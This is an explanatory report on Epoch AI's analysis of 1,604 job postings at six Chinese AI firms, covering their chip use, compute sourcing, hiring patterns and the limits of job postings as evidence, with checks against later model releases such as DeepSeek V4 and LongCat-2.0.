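# Epoch AI's analysis of 1,604 Chinese AI job postings

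## The analysis and the six companies

On 24 June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), an analysis of openings at six Chinese artificial-intelligence companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. The researchers tried to work out which chips the companies use, where they get their computing power, who they sell to and what they plan to build. Western observers mostly follow Chinese AI through technical papers and the news. The researchers reasoned that job postings would also reveal something about a company's constraints and ambitions, because the company has to describe the skills it needs.

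Epoch AI concluded that the companies still rely on chips from the American firm Nvidia but are trying out Chinese ones. Its best guess was that Chinese chips are often used to run finished models but rarely to train the largest ones from scratch. The startups among the six companies rent computing power from Chinese cloud providers and have begun to build their own data centres. For commercial roles, Z.ai mostly wants people to sell to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot mostly want marketers. The startups focus on language models, but ByteDance and Alibaba also hire for robots and wearable devices. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. American hiring is more concentrated, with about 85% in San Francisco alone. The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs.

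### Epoch AI and its newsletter

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on the development of AI. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine-learning models, and became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute. It now keeps databases of AI chips, models and data centres, and runs its own tests of new models.

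Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. The largest grant listed in its *Funders* is $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the four American labs used for comparison in the job-postings analysis. None of the six Chinese companies is on Epoch's published list of clients. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a wider portfolio.

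Cheryl Wu, the first author, wrote the analysis with Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho and did some of its translation. Ho was one of the seven members of Epoch AI's founding team. Denain is a graduate student at Berkeley who works mainly on the inner workings and robustness of neural networks. He had earlier used the same method on American companies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) read the openings at the four American labs in early March and found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings within a year.

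*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* came out in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter for its more opinionated or informal writing. A notice at the top of the newsletter edition attributes the views solely to the authors, Wu, Denain and Ho, so "Epoch's conclusions" is shorthand for what the three of them think, which the institute as a whole has not endorsed. The tone fits the newsletter. Firm claims and guesses sometimes appear within a few paragraphs of each other, and a reader has to keep track of which is which. For example, the authors call one ByteDance posting a "smoking gun" but label their view on domestic chips a best guess.

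### Some vocabulary

Understanding the conclusions about chips requires a few terms. A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers in stages.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and modern models train on trillions of them. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's dataset for its M3 model, which mixed text with images, exceeded 100 trillion tokens. Pre-training a large model takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one faulty chip or slow connection can delay the rest.

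After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to shape its behaviour and skills. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with self-feedback in its October 2026 update of V4.1-Flash to make the model better at completing a whole software project from scratch, according to 宋 (2026), a reporter at the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资*.

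Inference means running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes little computing, but a popular service has to produce answers all day. A company can spread this work over many separate groups of chips and switch one group to a new supplier's chips without changing the others. This makes an unfamiliar chip easier to try in inference than in pre-training.

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Most existing AI code relies on it, so engineers have to adapt that code to run on domestic chips, meaning those designed in China, such as Huawei's Ascend line or Cambricon's processors. They then have to tune it to run fast. A company that advertises for CUDA experts therefore very probably has Nvidia chips for them to work on.

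### The six companies

Four of the six are startups whose main business is AI models. The other two, ByteDance and Alibaba, are platform companies, meaning large internet firms that have an AI model team.

**DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its V3 and R1 models. It released V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September, and by October its annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took no outside money until 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) put the first round at more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, and reported the unusual condition that investors other than a state-backed fund got no votes. The round closed at the end of June, around a week after Epoch's snapshot, so most of the new money could not yet have affected the hiring shown in the postings. A second round valued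 the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

**Moonshot**, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026), the company described Kimi K3, from July 2026, as the world's largest open-weight system. Open-weight means that the developer publishes the model's parameters so that others can run it. Moonshot has since released K3.1. A final private round valued the company at about $50 billion, and it is heading for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). DeepSeek is also considering a listing early that year.

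**MiniMax**, in Shanghai, makes language models and consumer products such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by November its shares had fallen below their issue price. On 3 December it announced M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. M4 uses only 66 billion of them per token, which keeps down running costs. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reported that the shares rose by as much as 48% the next day.

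**Z.ai**, also in Beijing, was formerly called Zhipu AI, a name many sources still use. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its models are called GLM, and the current one is GLM-5.4. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong a day before MiniMax. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). The snapshot was taken the next day, so it shows Z.ai's hiring near the top of a boom. By 1 December the company was worth around HK$185 billion, based on figures in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026).

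**ByteDance** is the privately held parent of TikTok. Its model team, Seed, develops the models behind Doubao, the company's chatbot.

**Alibaba**, the e-commerce group, trades in Hong Kong and New York. Its model team is Qwen, whose top model in late 2026 is Qwen4 Max. The team released a smaller open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Alibaba also designs AI chips under the name T-Head and rents out computing power. It is an investor in Moonshot, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, so the startups and the platform companies are less separate than those labels suggest.

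The startups are much smaller than the other two companies. In April 2026 Moonshot had about 300 employees, MiniMax more than 400 and Zhipu more than 1,000, while China's internet giants had tens of thousands. These figures come from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), so they are best treated as orders of magnitude.

Epoch handles Seed and Qwen differently because they are research teams inside ByteDance and Alibaba, not because of their size. A startup has to find its own customers, so its openings for salespeople and marketers reflect its own commercial choices, but the parents of Seed and Qwen may well make those choices for them. If Seed advertises no sales jobs, that could be because ByteDance's existing sales force does the selling. Denain and Hutcheson had met the same problem in America with Google DeepMind, whose openings revealed little about sales because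 Google distributes its Gemini models. Wu and colleagues therefore left out Seed and Qwen when they compared go-to-market roles, meaning jobs in finding, winning and serving customers. They also left out DeepSeek, because the investment firm High-Flyer backs it and because it had only one sales posting, so the comparison covers only Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. The comparisons of chips, products, location and experience include ByteDance and Alibaba.

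### The data

The 1,604 postings are the jobs open on the six companies' careers sites on one day, 23 June 2026, so they cannot show whether any kind of hiring was growing or shrinking. Denain and Hutcheson, by contrast, could report that sales hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI had risen over a year.

The companies do not contribute equally. DeepSeek had 47 postings, just under 3% of the total. Wu and colleagues give no such count for the other five, but ByteDance and Alibaba probably supply a large part of the set, since 1,604 openings is close to the entire combined staff of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu in April. DeepSeek therefore has little effect on figures that pool all six companies. For example, 63% of located postings listed Beijing, and that share would barely change if DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, doubled its hiring. Statements about DeepSeek alone rest on only 47 postings, so one unusual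 posting is 2% of the sample.

The authors made a table of eight product areas, including coding, voice, robotics and cars, and marked the areas in which each company had at least one posting. The table doesn't show how many postings there were. An empty cell is weak evidence that a company isn't working in an area, since it may already have a team with no vacancies.

Either Wu or Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, translated each line, and the analysis does not mark which. This hardly matters for most purposes, because names such as CUDA and Ascend are the same in both languages, but it could matter where a conclusion depends on the exact meaning of a Chinese phrase.

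The chart comparing experience requirements uses a different set of 1,258 postings, also from 23 June, for technical staff at the six Chinese companies and the four American labs. Epoch AI included a posting if it stated a minimum number of years of experience or belonged to campus recruitment, the formal channel through which Chinese companies hire students and recent graduates. It counted campus postings as requiring zero years. The 1,258 postings are not a subset of the 1,604 because they include American jobs. They also exclude the Chinese sales and marketing jobs in the larger set, as well as technical postings that met neither condition.

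## What a job posting can show about a company's plans

Companies have little reason to lie in a job posting, because asking for the wrong skills attracts the wrong applicants, but they do have reasons to be vague, to leave things out and to ask for more than they need. How far an outsider can trust a posting depends on what they want to learn from it. Wu and colleagues use three kinds of reasoning, which can go wrong in different ways: they read the wording of single postings, compare counts and shares, and occasionally consider what no posting mentions.

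### Wording

The clearest example of drawing a conclusion from a posting's wording is ByteDance's opening for an engineer to speed up its inference software with CUDA, which would make little sense if the company had no Nvidia chips. One posting is enough for this argument, even if ByteDance never fills the job, because the work already exists.

Many postings end with a list of preferred experience, which is weaker evidence of a company's plans than the duties are. The tools on that list may be ones the team uses every day, ones it is considering, or ones the hiring manager would like a candidate to know. Requirements also depend on how many people are looking for work, so higher requirements don't necessarily mean that the jobs have become harder. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, cite research showing that employers raised their education and experience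 requirements during the Great Recession, when applicants were plentiful.

A company can also advertise for people to do something it has never done. Such a posting can show what the company plans, but it is easy to report the plan as an accomplishment. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, warned against this kind of mistake in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. Qian argued that Americans who oppose slowing down AI development because China might catch up often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole landscape. The ambitions mostly come from central government policy documents. As for resources, Qian noted that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

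Qian's essay is about views of Chinese AI in general and doesn't discuss job postings, though its warning about ambitions also applies to them. Z.ai's two robotics openings are good evidence that it wants to work on robots, but they don't show that it has built one.

Some of the text in a posting may not describe the job, because the writer can paste in an old version or accept whatever a language model produces. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton ran a field experiment on an online labour market, offering randomly chosen employers a first draft written by AI. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not rise. Their postings were also more generic. About three-quarters of the employers accepted the offer, and most of those left the draft unedited, according to the MIT Sloan School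 of Management. A ByteDance team that names a particular Nvidia software library has probably given its posting more thought than those employers did. Copying is a bigger worry for general phrases about innovation or a passion for AI, which could appear in any company's postings.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of job postings carries information about the future. Chen and colleagues analysed 14 million postings by Chinese listed firms from 2018 to 2022. They looked for skills that O\*NET, an American database of occupations, did not associate with a job in 2018 but did in its 2022 revision. Firms with more AI patents asked for more of these skills before the revision came out. These firms also used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with" and described the same job more consistently, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the firms understood their needs better. The consistency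 is weak evidence of this, since pasting one description into several postings would have the same effect. The result about future skills is more convincing, but it is an average over millions of postings, so it gives little guidance on whether to believe any one of them.

### Counts and shares

Counting postings can show where a company is putting its effort. Epoch's March 2026 study of American labs relied on counts more than the June analysis did. Denain and Hutcheson compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's March openings with those of a year earlier.

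| Openings | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market share, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market share, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Share for helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Share for helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research share, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Number of chip-design roles, March 2026 | 0 | 21 |

Go-to-market was the largest category at both companies. Much of its growth came from technical staff who help customers use AI, such as "forward deployed engineers". Denain and Hutcheson took this as a sign that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. They also concluded that the US was still the main market by a wide margin, because more than half of each company's sales openings were there. Neither company discloses its revenue by region, so outsiders can't check this.

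A rising share does not necessarily mean more jobs. Anthropic's go-to-market share would also have risen if the company had stopped advertising for researchers. Revenue was growing fast at both companies, so this is probably not the main explanation, but the percentages alone do not rule it out.

Denain and Hutcheson cautioned that postings describe the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. They noted that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one posting for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none.

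Job advertisements generally lead to hiring, and fairly soon. In *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth*, Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) linked Danish online advertisements from 2003 to 2009 to records of who worked where. Posting an advertisement was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in a firm's monthly hiring rate, more than 70% above the rate without one. About two-thirds of the extra hiring came in the month of the posting or the month after.

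This result mostly concerns whether a firm advertised at all. Bagger and colleagues largely avoided using the number of advertisements, partly because one advertisement can cover several positions, but a share of openings depends on that number. They also found that firms advertise more after employees leave, especially when the employees go to other jobs. Some of Anthropic's sales openings may therefore be meant to replace people who left, and a careers page doesn't show which ones.

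Firms make many hires without advertising. Bagger and colleagues mention an American survey of employers in which 42% of hires were at firms that reported no vacancies. The mismatch between postings and hiring also varies by occupation. According to LMI Institute's *Understanding how to use job postings better in predicting hiring activity*, computing jobs made up 7% of expired postings but 4% of job changes, while construction made up 2% of postings and 6% of job changes. At AI labs the biggest gap is probably in senior research. If a lab recruits its best-known researchers through personal contacts, the research shares of 12% and 7% underestimate how much of its hiring is for research.

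Other postings never lead to a hire. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024), a study of "ghost jobs" that employers advertise without trying to fill, includes an estimate from Lisa Simon, chief economist of the analytics firm Revelio Labs, that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018 and one in two by 2024. Some of these employers did want to hire eventually, and advertised to keep a supply of candidates in fields where few people have the right skills. AI research seems likely to be one of those fields. Such a posting is still a clue to the company's interests, but counting it as a planned job would be a mistake.

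Across a whole economy these problems matter less. *Survey vs Scraped Data*, a study of the Netherlands from 2007 to 2014, found that vacancies collected from the web followed similar trends to the official statistics. Postings are also a reasonable guide to the use of technology. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) compared mentions of generative AI in 2024 postings with a survey of workers, occupation by occupation, and found a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found a strong correspondence between industries' mentions of generative AI in American postings and in companies' calls with investors.

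These tests cover occupations, industries and a country, while Epoch compares go-to-market roles at only three Chinese startups. With so few companies, errors are unlikely to cancel out. If Moonshot finds its salespeople through personal contacts and MiniMax advertises for them, their postings will differ even if they hire the same number. A large gap between two companies, such as 21 chip roles against none, is more reliable evidence than a gap of a few percentage points.

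### Absence

The absence of a posting is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. For example, in March Denain and Hutcheson found no chip-design openings at Anthropic and wrote that the company had no chip project of its own. In April Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering one. On 5 August the company confirmed that it was building an in-house team to design chips for its Claude models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*.

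By then Anthropic also had a job listing for the team, which offered $320,000 to $485,000 and asked for engineers who had personally helped finish and ship chip designs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026). The zero in March may well have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the company would do five months later. Newspaper readers probably heard about the idea before anyone who watched only the careers page.

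How much a lack of job postings shows depends on whether the company would have advertised if it were doing the work. Chip design needs many specialists, so a company with a serious project would find it hard not to advertise. Data labelling, in which people produce or check examples for training, is easier to hide. xAI had 27 openings for this kind of work in March, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated roles. Denain and Hutcheson explained that other labs also rely on human labellers at scale but tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible.

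Wu and colleagues found nothing about foreign computing power in the Chinese postings and drew no conclusion either way.

### What became of the March predictions

Denain and Hutcheson thought that postings were most informative about new products. Nine months later it is possible to check some of their examples.

OpenAI's 21 chip roles belonged to a project that has since produced a chip. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a processor for inference, on 24 June 2026. Test samples were already running in the laboratory, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip in data centres by the end of the year, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*. The companies took nine months to go from the first design to one ready for manufacture, so the work must have begun by about September 2025. The March postings therefore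 showed a project already well under way.

Denain and Hutcheson used OpenAI's 15 openings for its consumer device to try to work out what the device was. One opening was for camera software on a battery-powered portable device, another was for research on running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. They guessed that it was a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

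Bloomberg reported in July that the first device would be a screen-free speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*). Ive, formerly Apple's head of design, is developing it with OpenAI. The camera and battery match Denain and Hutcheson's guess, but they did not work out that the device was a speaker. MacRumors had already reported a speaker with a camera in February, before Epoch collected its data (*Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, 2026). The device was not yet on sale in late November, and a lawsuit by Apple could change its specifications, according to Sen (*Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device*).

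The March study also mentioned an OpenAI role for a platform that would train people, certify their skills and match them with employers. By June ChatGPT could search for jobs and help users write a CV, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a career platform with job search*. This is only part of what the posting described, since the listings come from sites such as Indeed, where users still have to apply. It was also expected, because OpenAI had announced plans for a jobs platform in September 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI's new tool will see ChatGPT try and help you*.

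Two of these three products have at least partly appeared, and the third looks roughly as predicted. But none of the postings clearly revealed a product that nobody outside the company knew about. They were more useful for adding details to projects already known or under way. The same is probably true of the Chinese postings, although their details may be more useful because less news about those companies reaches Western readers.

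### Earlier studies of Chinese postings

Wu and colleagues describe their method as "rarely explored". This is fair if it means inferring the strategies of a few leading AI companies from their careers pages, but the broader idea of studying Chinese AI through job postings is several years old.

One large earlier study, *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022), came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It aimed to measure demand for AI workers in China, on which official statistics were scarce. The researchers worked with AMPLYFI, a British machine-learning company, which downloaded 10.1 million postings from four Chinese job boards between February and July 2021. After removing 3.3 million duplicates, AMPLYFI trained a program to sort the remaining 6.8 million into two technical groups, two non-technical groups and a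 group with no connection to AI.

The program put 31% of the postings in one of the four AI groups, but these groups covered anyone who could work on an AI product with a little extra training, including some IT support staff and purchasing agents. Even in the main technical group, only 10% of postings contained an AI keyword such as "machine learning". The 31% is therefore better understood as the share of jobs for people who could be useful to an AI project.

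The study could measure the education and experience employers asked for, the pay they offered, and where the jobs were. It could not show how demand had changed. All the postings were still active in 2021, but some dated from September 2016. About 95% came from one board, 51Job, partly because the other boards had different defences against automated collection. Gehlhaus and colleagues warned against most comparisons with America, because their American data covered job boards much more fully. They left the question of which companies were hiring to later papers.

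Chinese institutions were using similar data before CSET. In 2020, a centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used its own data and data from the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin to estimate shortages of AI workers. It found about 13 candidates for every 100 algorithm research positions. Chinese media routinely report on such shortages, and news outlets have drawn on data from Maimai, a professional network similar to LinkedIn. Chen and colleagues' study of 14 million postings is a more recent academic example. Journalists also use individual postings. The Straits Times learned from one that Moonshot planned to operate in Singapore.

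Epoch's sample is tiny by comparison, but it comes from the companies' own websites. Gehlhaus and colleagues had trouble finding specialised and senior jobs on the job boards, and suspected that employers used their own websites and personal contacts to fill them.

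## Which chips the companies use

Epoch's conclusions about chips start from three postings, two by ByteDance and one by Z.ai. Each is good evidence that the company uses, or wants to use, a certain kind of chip. None gives the number of chips, so the postings can't show which supplier a company depends on most.

### The three postings

ByteDance's CUDA posting, for an "Inference GPU Performance Optimization Expert", also calls for TensorRT-LLM, a library for running language models on Nvidia chips, so ByteDance almost certainly runs models on Nvidia hardware. The posting doesn't show what share of ByteDance's traffic runs on Nvidia chips, how many of them it has, how old they are, or whether it owns them or rents them abroad.

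ByteDance's Seed team also advertised for an "AI heterogeneous computing optimization expert". Heterogeneous computing means using several kinds of processor together. Seed preferred applicants who could get good performance from Huawei's Ascend chips, Cambricon's chips or similar ones. A preference alone would normally be weak evidence, but the job title suggests the same thing, since a team with only Nvidia chips would have little use for such an expert. Seed therefore probably intends to use domestic chips and may already do so. The posting lists inference, training and communication between chips together, so it doesn't show which of these Seed has in mind. Wu and colleagues concluded only that ByteDance was looking into other kinds of computing, which the posting supports.

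Z.ai's posting told applicants that the team had developed GLM-Image, its flagship image generator, in early 2026 and had trained it entirely on domestic chips. This means that Z.ai has already fully trained at least one model without Nvidia chips. The quoted passage doesn't specify which chips Z.ai used or how many.

GLM-Image is also small. It has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think the companies' largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. Z.ai's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion, about 46 times as many. Comparing parameter counts may exaggerate the difference in the difficulty of training, because GLM-5 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token. If GLM-Image uses all 16 billion, GLM-5 needs only two and a half times as much computation per token. The amount of training data matters just as much, but Wu and colleagues give no figure for it.

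### Epoch's best guess

Wu and colleagues' best guess was that domestic chips are common in inference but rare in pre-training large models. They allowed that a company might also use them to post-train a large model or to train a small one such as GLM-Image.

Wu and colleagues must have based the guess partly on general knowledge of the industry, although they don't say which parts. The postings alone don't support it and, if anything, suggest the reverse, because the one that proves the use of Nvidia chips is about inference and the one that proves the use of domestic chips is about training. Wu and colleagues admit that the postings also don't show how close the companies are to independence from Western chips. To judge that, they write, one would need to know how much computing power the companies have and how they use it.

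Shen (2026) expressed the same view a week before Epoch published. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* reported that Chinese developers had widely adopted domestic chips for inference, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Such a model may still have existed, because Chinese companies often don't disclose their training hardware. A company that discloses nothing may have used domestic chips, Nvidia chips it bought legally years ago, or Nvidia chips it would rather not discuss.

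### GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4

The developers' own technical papers don't support the much larger role that many websites give Huawei in training DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5. For example, labindex's *deepseek v4* describes V4 as the first frontier-scale model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, without relying on Nvidia or CUDA at any point. If this and similar claims about GLM-5 were true, Epoch's guess would have been wrong about two of its six companies when it was published.

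*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the pre-training in detail. The larger version, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and the paper explains how DeepSeek set the learning rate and dealt with unstable training. It doesn't name the chips used, but it mentions Ascend when describing a technique for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips spend a lot of time sending data to each other. DeepSeek found a way to do most of this sending while the chips are calculating, and tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. It made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The version of the code it released is for CUDA, so labindex's claim about CUDA is false.

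Other details suggest that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. To get identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference, the engineers replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for multiplying matrices, with their own software. They also describe giving each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor), Nvidia's name for the processing units on its chips, a separate block of memory in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each parameter. Ascend chips have a different design, with cores that combine a unit for multiplying matrices and a unit for simpler operations, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains, so it would be odd to describe a training run on Ascend in terms of SMs.

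The dates also cast doubt on labindex's claim. Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR only in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, and DeepSeek released the preview of V4 on 24 April. DeepSeek would have had less than four months to install thousands of new chips, adapt its software, pre-train two models on more than 30 trillion tokens each and post-train both.

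There is probably some truth behind the story. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) mentions a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. "Training" can mean post-training, which would fit the exception that Wu and colleagues allowed for. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, Huawei announced on the day of the release that its Ascend systems supported V4 and that it had adapted one of them, the A3 supernode, for training the model, so Huawei's customers can train V4 further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that one group started from V4 models that DeepSeek had already finished and post-trained them on Ascend chips, adjusting every parameter. The group also continued the pre-training of the smaller V4-Flash with texts on operations research.

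The misunderstanding about GLM-5 probably comes from Z.ai's own wording. *GLM-5* (2026) states that the model was "full-stack adapted" to Chinese chips from the first day, and lists seven suppliers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. But the section explaining this covers only inference. The team compressed GLM-5 to fit on a single Huawei machine, merged many small operations into larger ones, and adapted two programs that serve models to users.

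The sections on training don't name the chips. However, Z.ai's researchers found during reinforcement learning that some fast versions of one operation, including one written in CUDA, made the model much worse after only a few steps, so they switched to a slower version. They could hardly have found this out without running CUDA code in training, which suggests they used Nvidia chips, at least for post-training. The paper doesn't show which chips Z.ai used for pre-training.

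Z.ai later trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Paul Triolo, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Triolo doesn't specify whether this included pre-training.

### LongCat-2.0

An exception appeared six days after Epoch's analysis. On 30 June, Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan did not name the maker of the chips.

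A standard formula gives a rough idea of the computing this took. Each parameter that a model uses for a token costs about six operations in training: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion of its parameters per token on average, so the calculation is

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham, who made this estimate, treats it as an order-of-magnitude figure because the formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another. The total parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a training run, since the estimate would be about 33 times higher if the model used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token.

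The same formula applies to the figures DeepSeek and Z.ai published. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used for Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Chips used for pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia |
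| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Chinese, maker unnamed |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Undisclosed |

By this measure, LongCat's training run was as large as that of DeepSeek's flagship model and larger than GLM-5's. LongCat is therefore a clear example of a large model pre-trained on domestic chips, which Wu and colleagues had thought rare.

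Meituan revealed that the chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham points out that this rules out Huawei's newer Ascend 910C and 950, and suggests the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. If the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei has reported for one of its own large training runs, the final run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan has not published the actual duration or the share of time lost to failures.

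Meituan had to work around the weakness of its chips. It split the training across the cluster in six ways and put 135 billion of the parameters into a kind of lookup table, which needs more memory but less calculation. It also arranged the machines in groups of up to 48, with fast connections inside each group, and found that this sped up pre-training by about 30%. The run finished without having to be restarted from an earlier saved version.

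LongCat is a good model but not a leading one. The Decoder reports that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two programming tests but lost to them on several tests of other skills. Cunningham places it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

Epoch could not have learned any of this from its postings, because Meituan was not one of the six companies. Wu and colleagues chose well-known AI developers, and Meituan's main business is delivery and local services. They mentioned Meituan in a note as an example of the non-AI firms in China that build good language models from scratch, but cited an earlier model with 560 billion parameters. The South China Morning Post had already hinted at the new model a week before Epoch published, when it tagged Shen's article with "LongCat-2.0-Preview".

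LongCat is a single exception, so training runs of this size on Chinese chips could still be rare. But it weakens one possible explanation for that rarity, which is that the chips can't handle such runs. If a delivery company could do it with chips that were probably a generation or more behind Huawei's best, DeepSeek or Z.ai presumably could have too. The process would have been slower and more troublesome, though, and a company that can still get Nvidia chips has little reason to accept that.

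### Why inference is easier than training

A model writes an answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the parameters in use from memory, and they do only a little arithmetic with each one, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. In training, the chips process many tokens at once and use each parameter many times after fetching it, so calculation is usually the bottleneck.

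Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed than in calculation speed. The better version of its current chip, the Ascend 950DT, can move 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300, according to Epoch AI. The B300 is almost seven times as fast at calculating with 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format.

Faults and slow connections between chips also slow training more than inference. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, Nvidia's system built around the B300, delivers as much inference as three to five Ascend chips but as much training as eight to ten. These ratios are approximate because they come from a model of how the systems behave, checked against some public test results.

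Huawei's chips suit some parts of inference better than others. Before a model can answer, it has to process the user's prompt, which, like training, takes a lot of calculation. Huawei made the 950PR for this stage and gave it slower memory because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. The 950DT, which has faster memory and compares best with Nvidia's chips, was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026. When Epoch collected the postings in June, companies using Huawei chips therefore had to use the 950PR or older models such as the 910C, which by Cunningham's estimate uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

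Software is also a problem, since Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, is far less mature, according to Epoch AI. Many companies serve models with vLLM, an open-source program. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes the Ascend version of vLLM as a separate, fast-changing codebase that rewrites large parts of the original and has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. The expert ByteDance Seed was looking for would probably do some of this software work.

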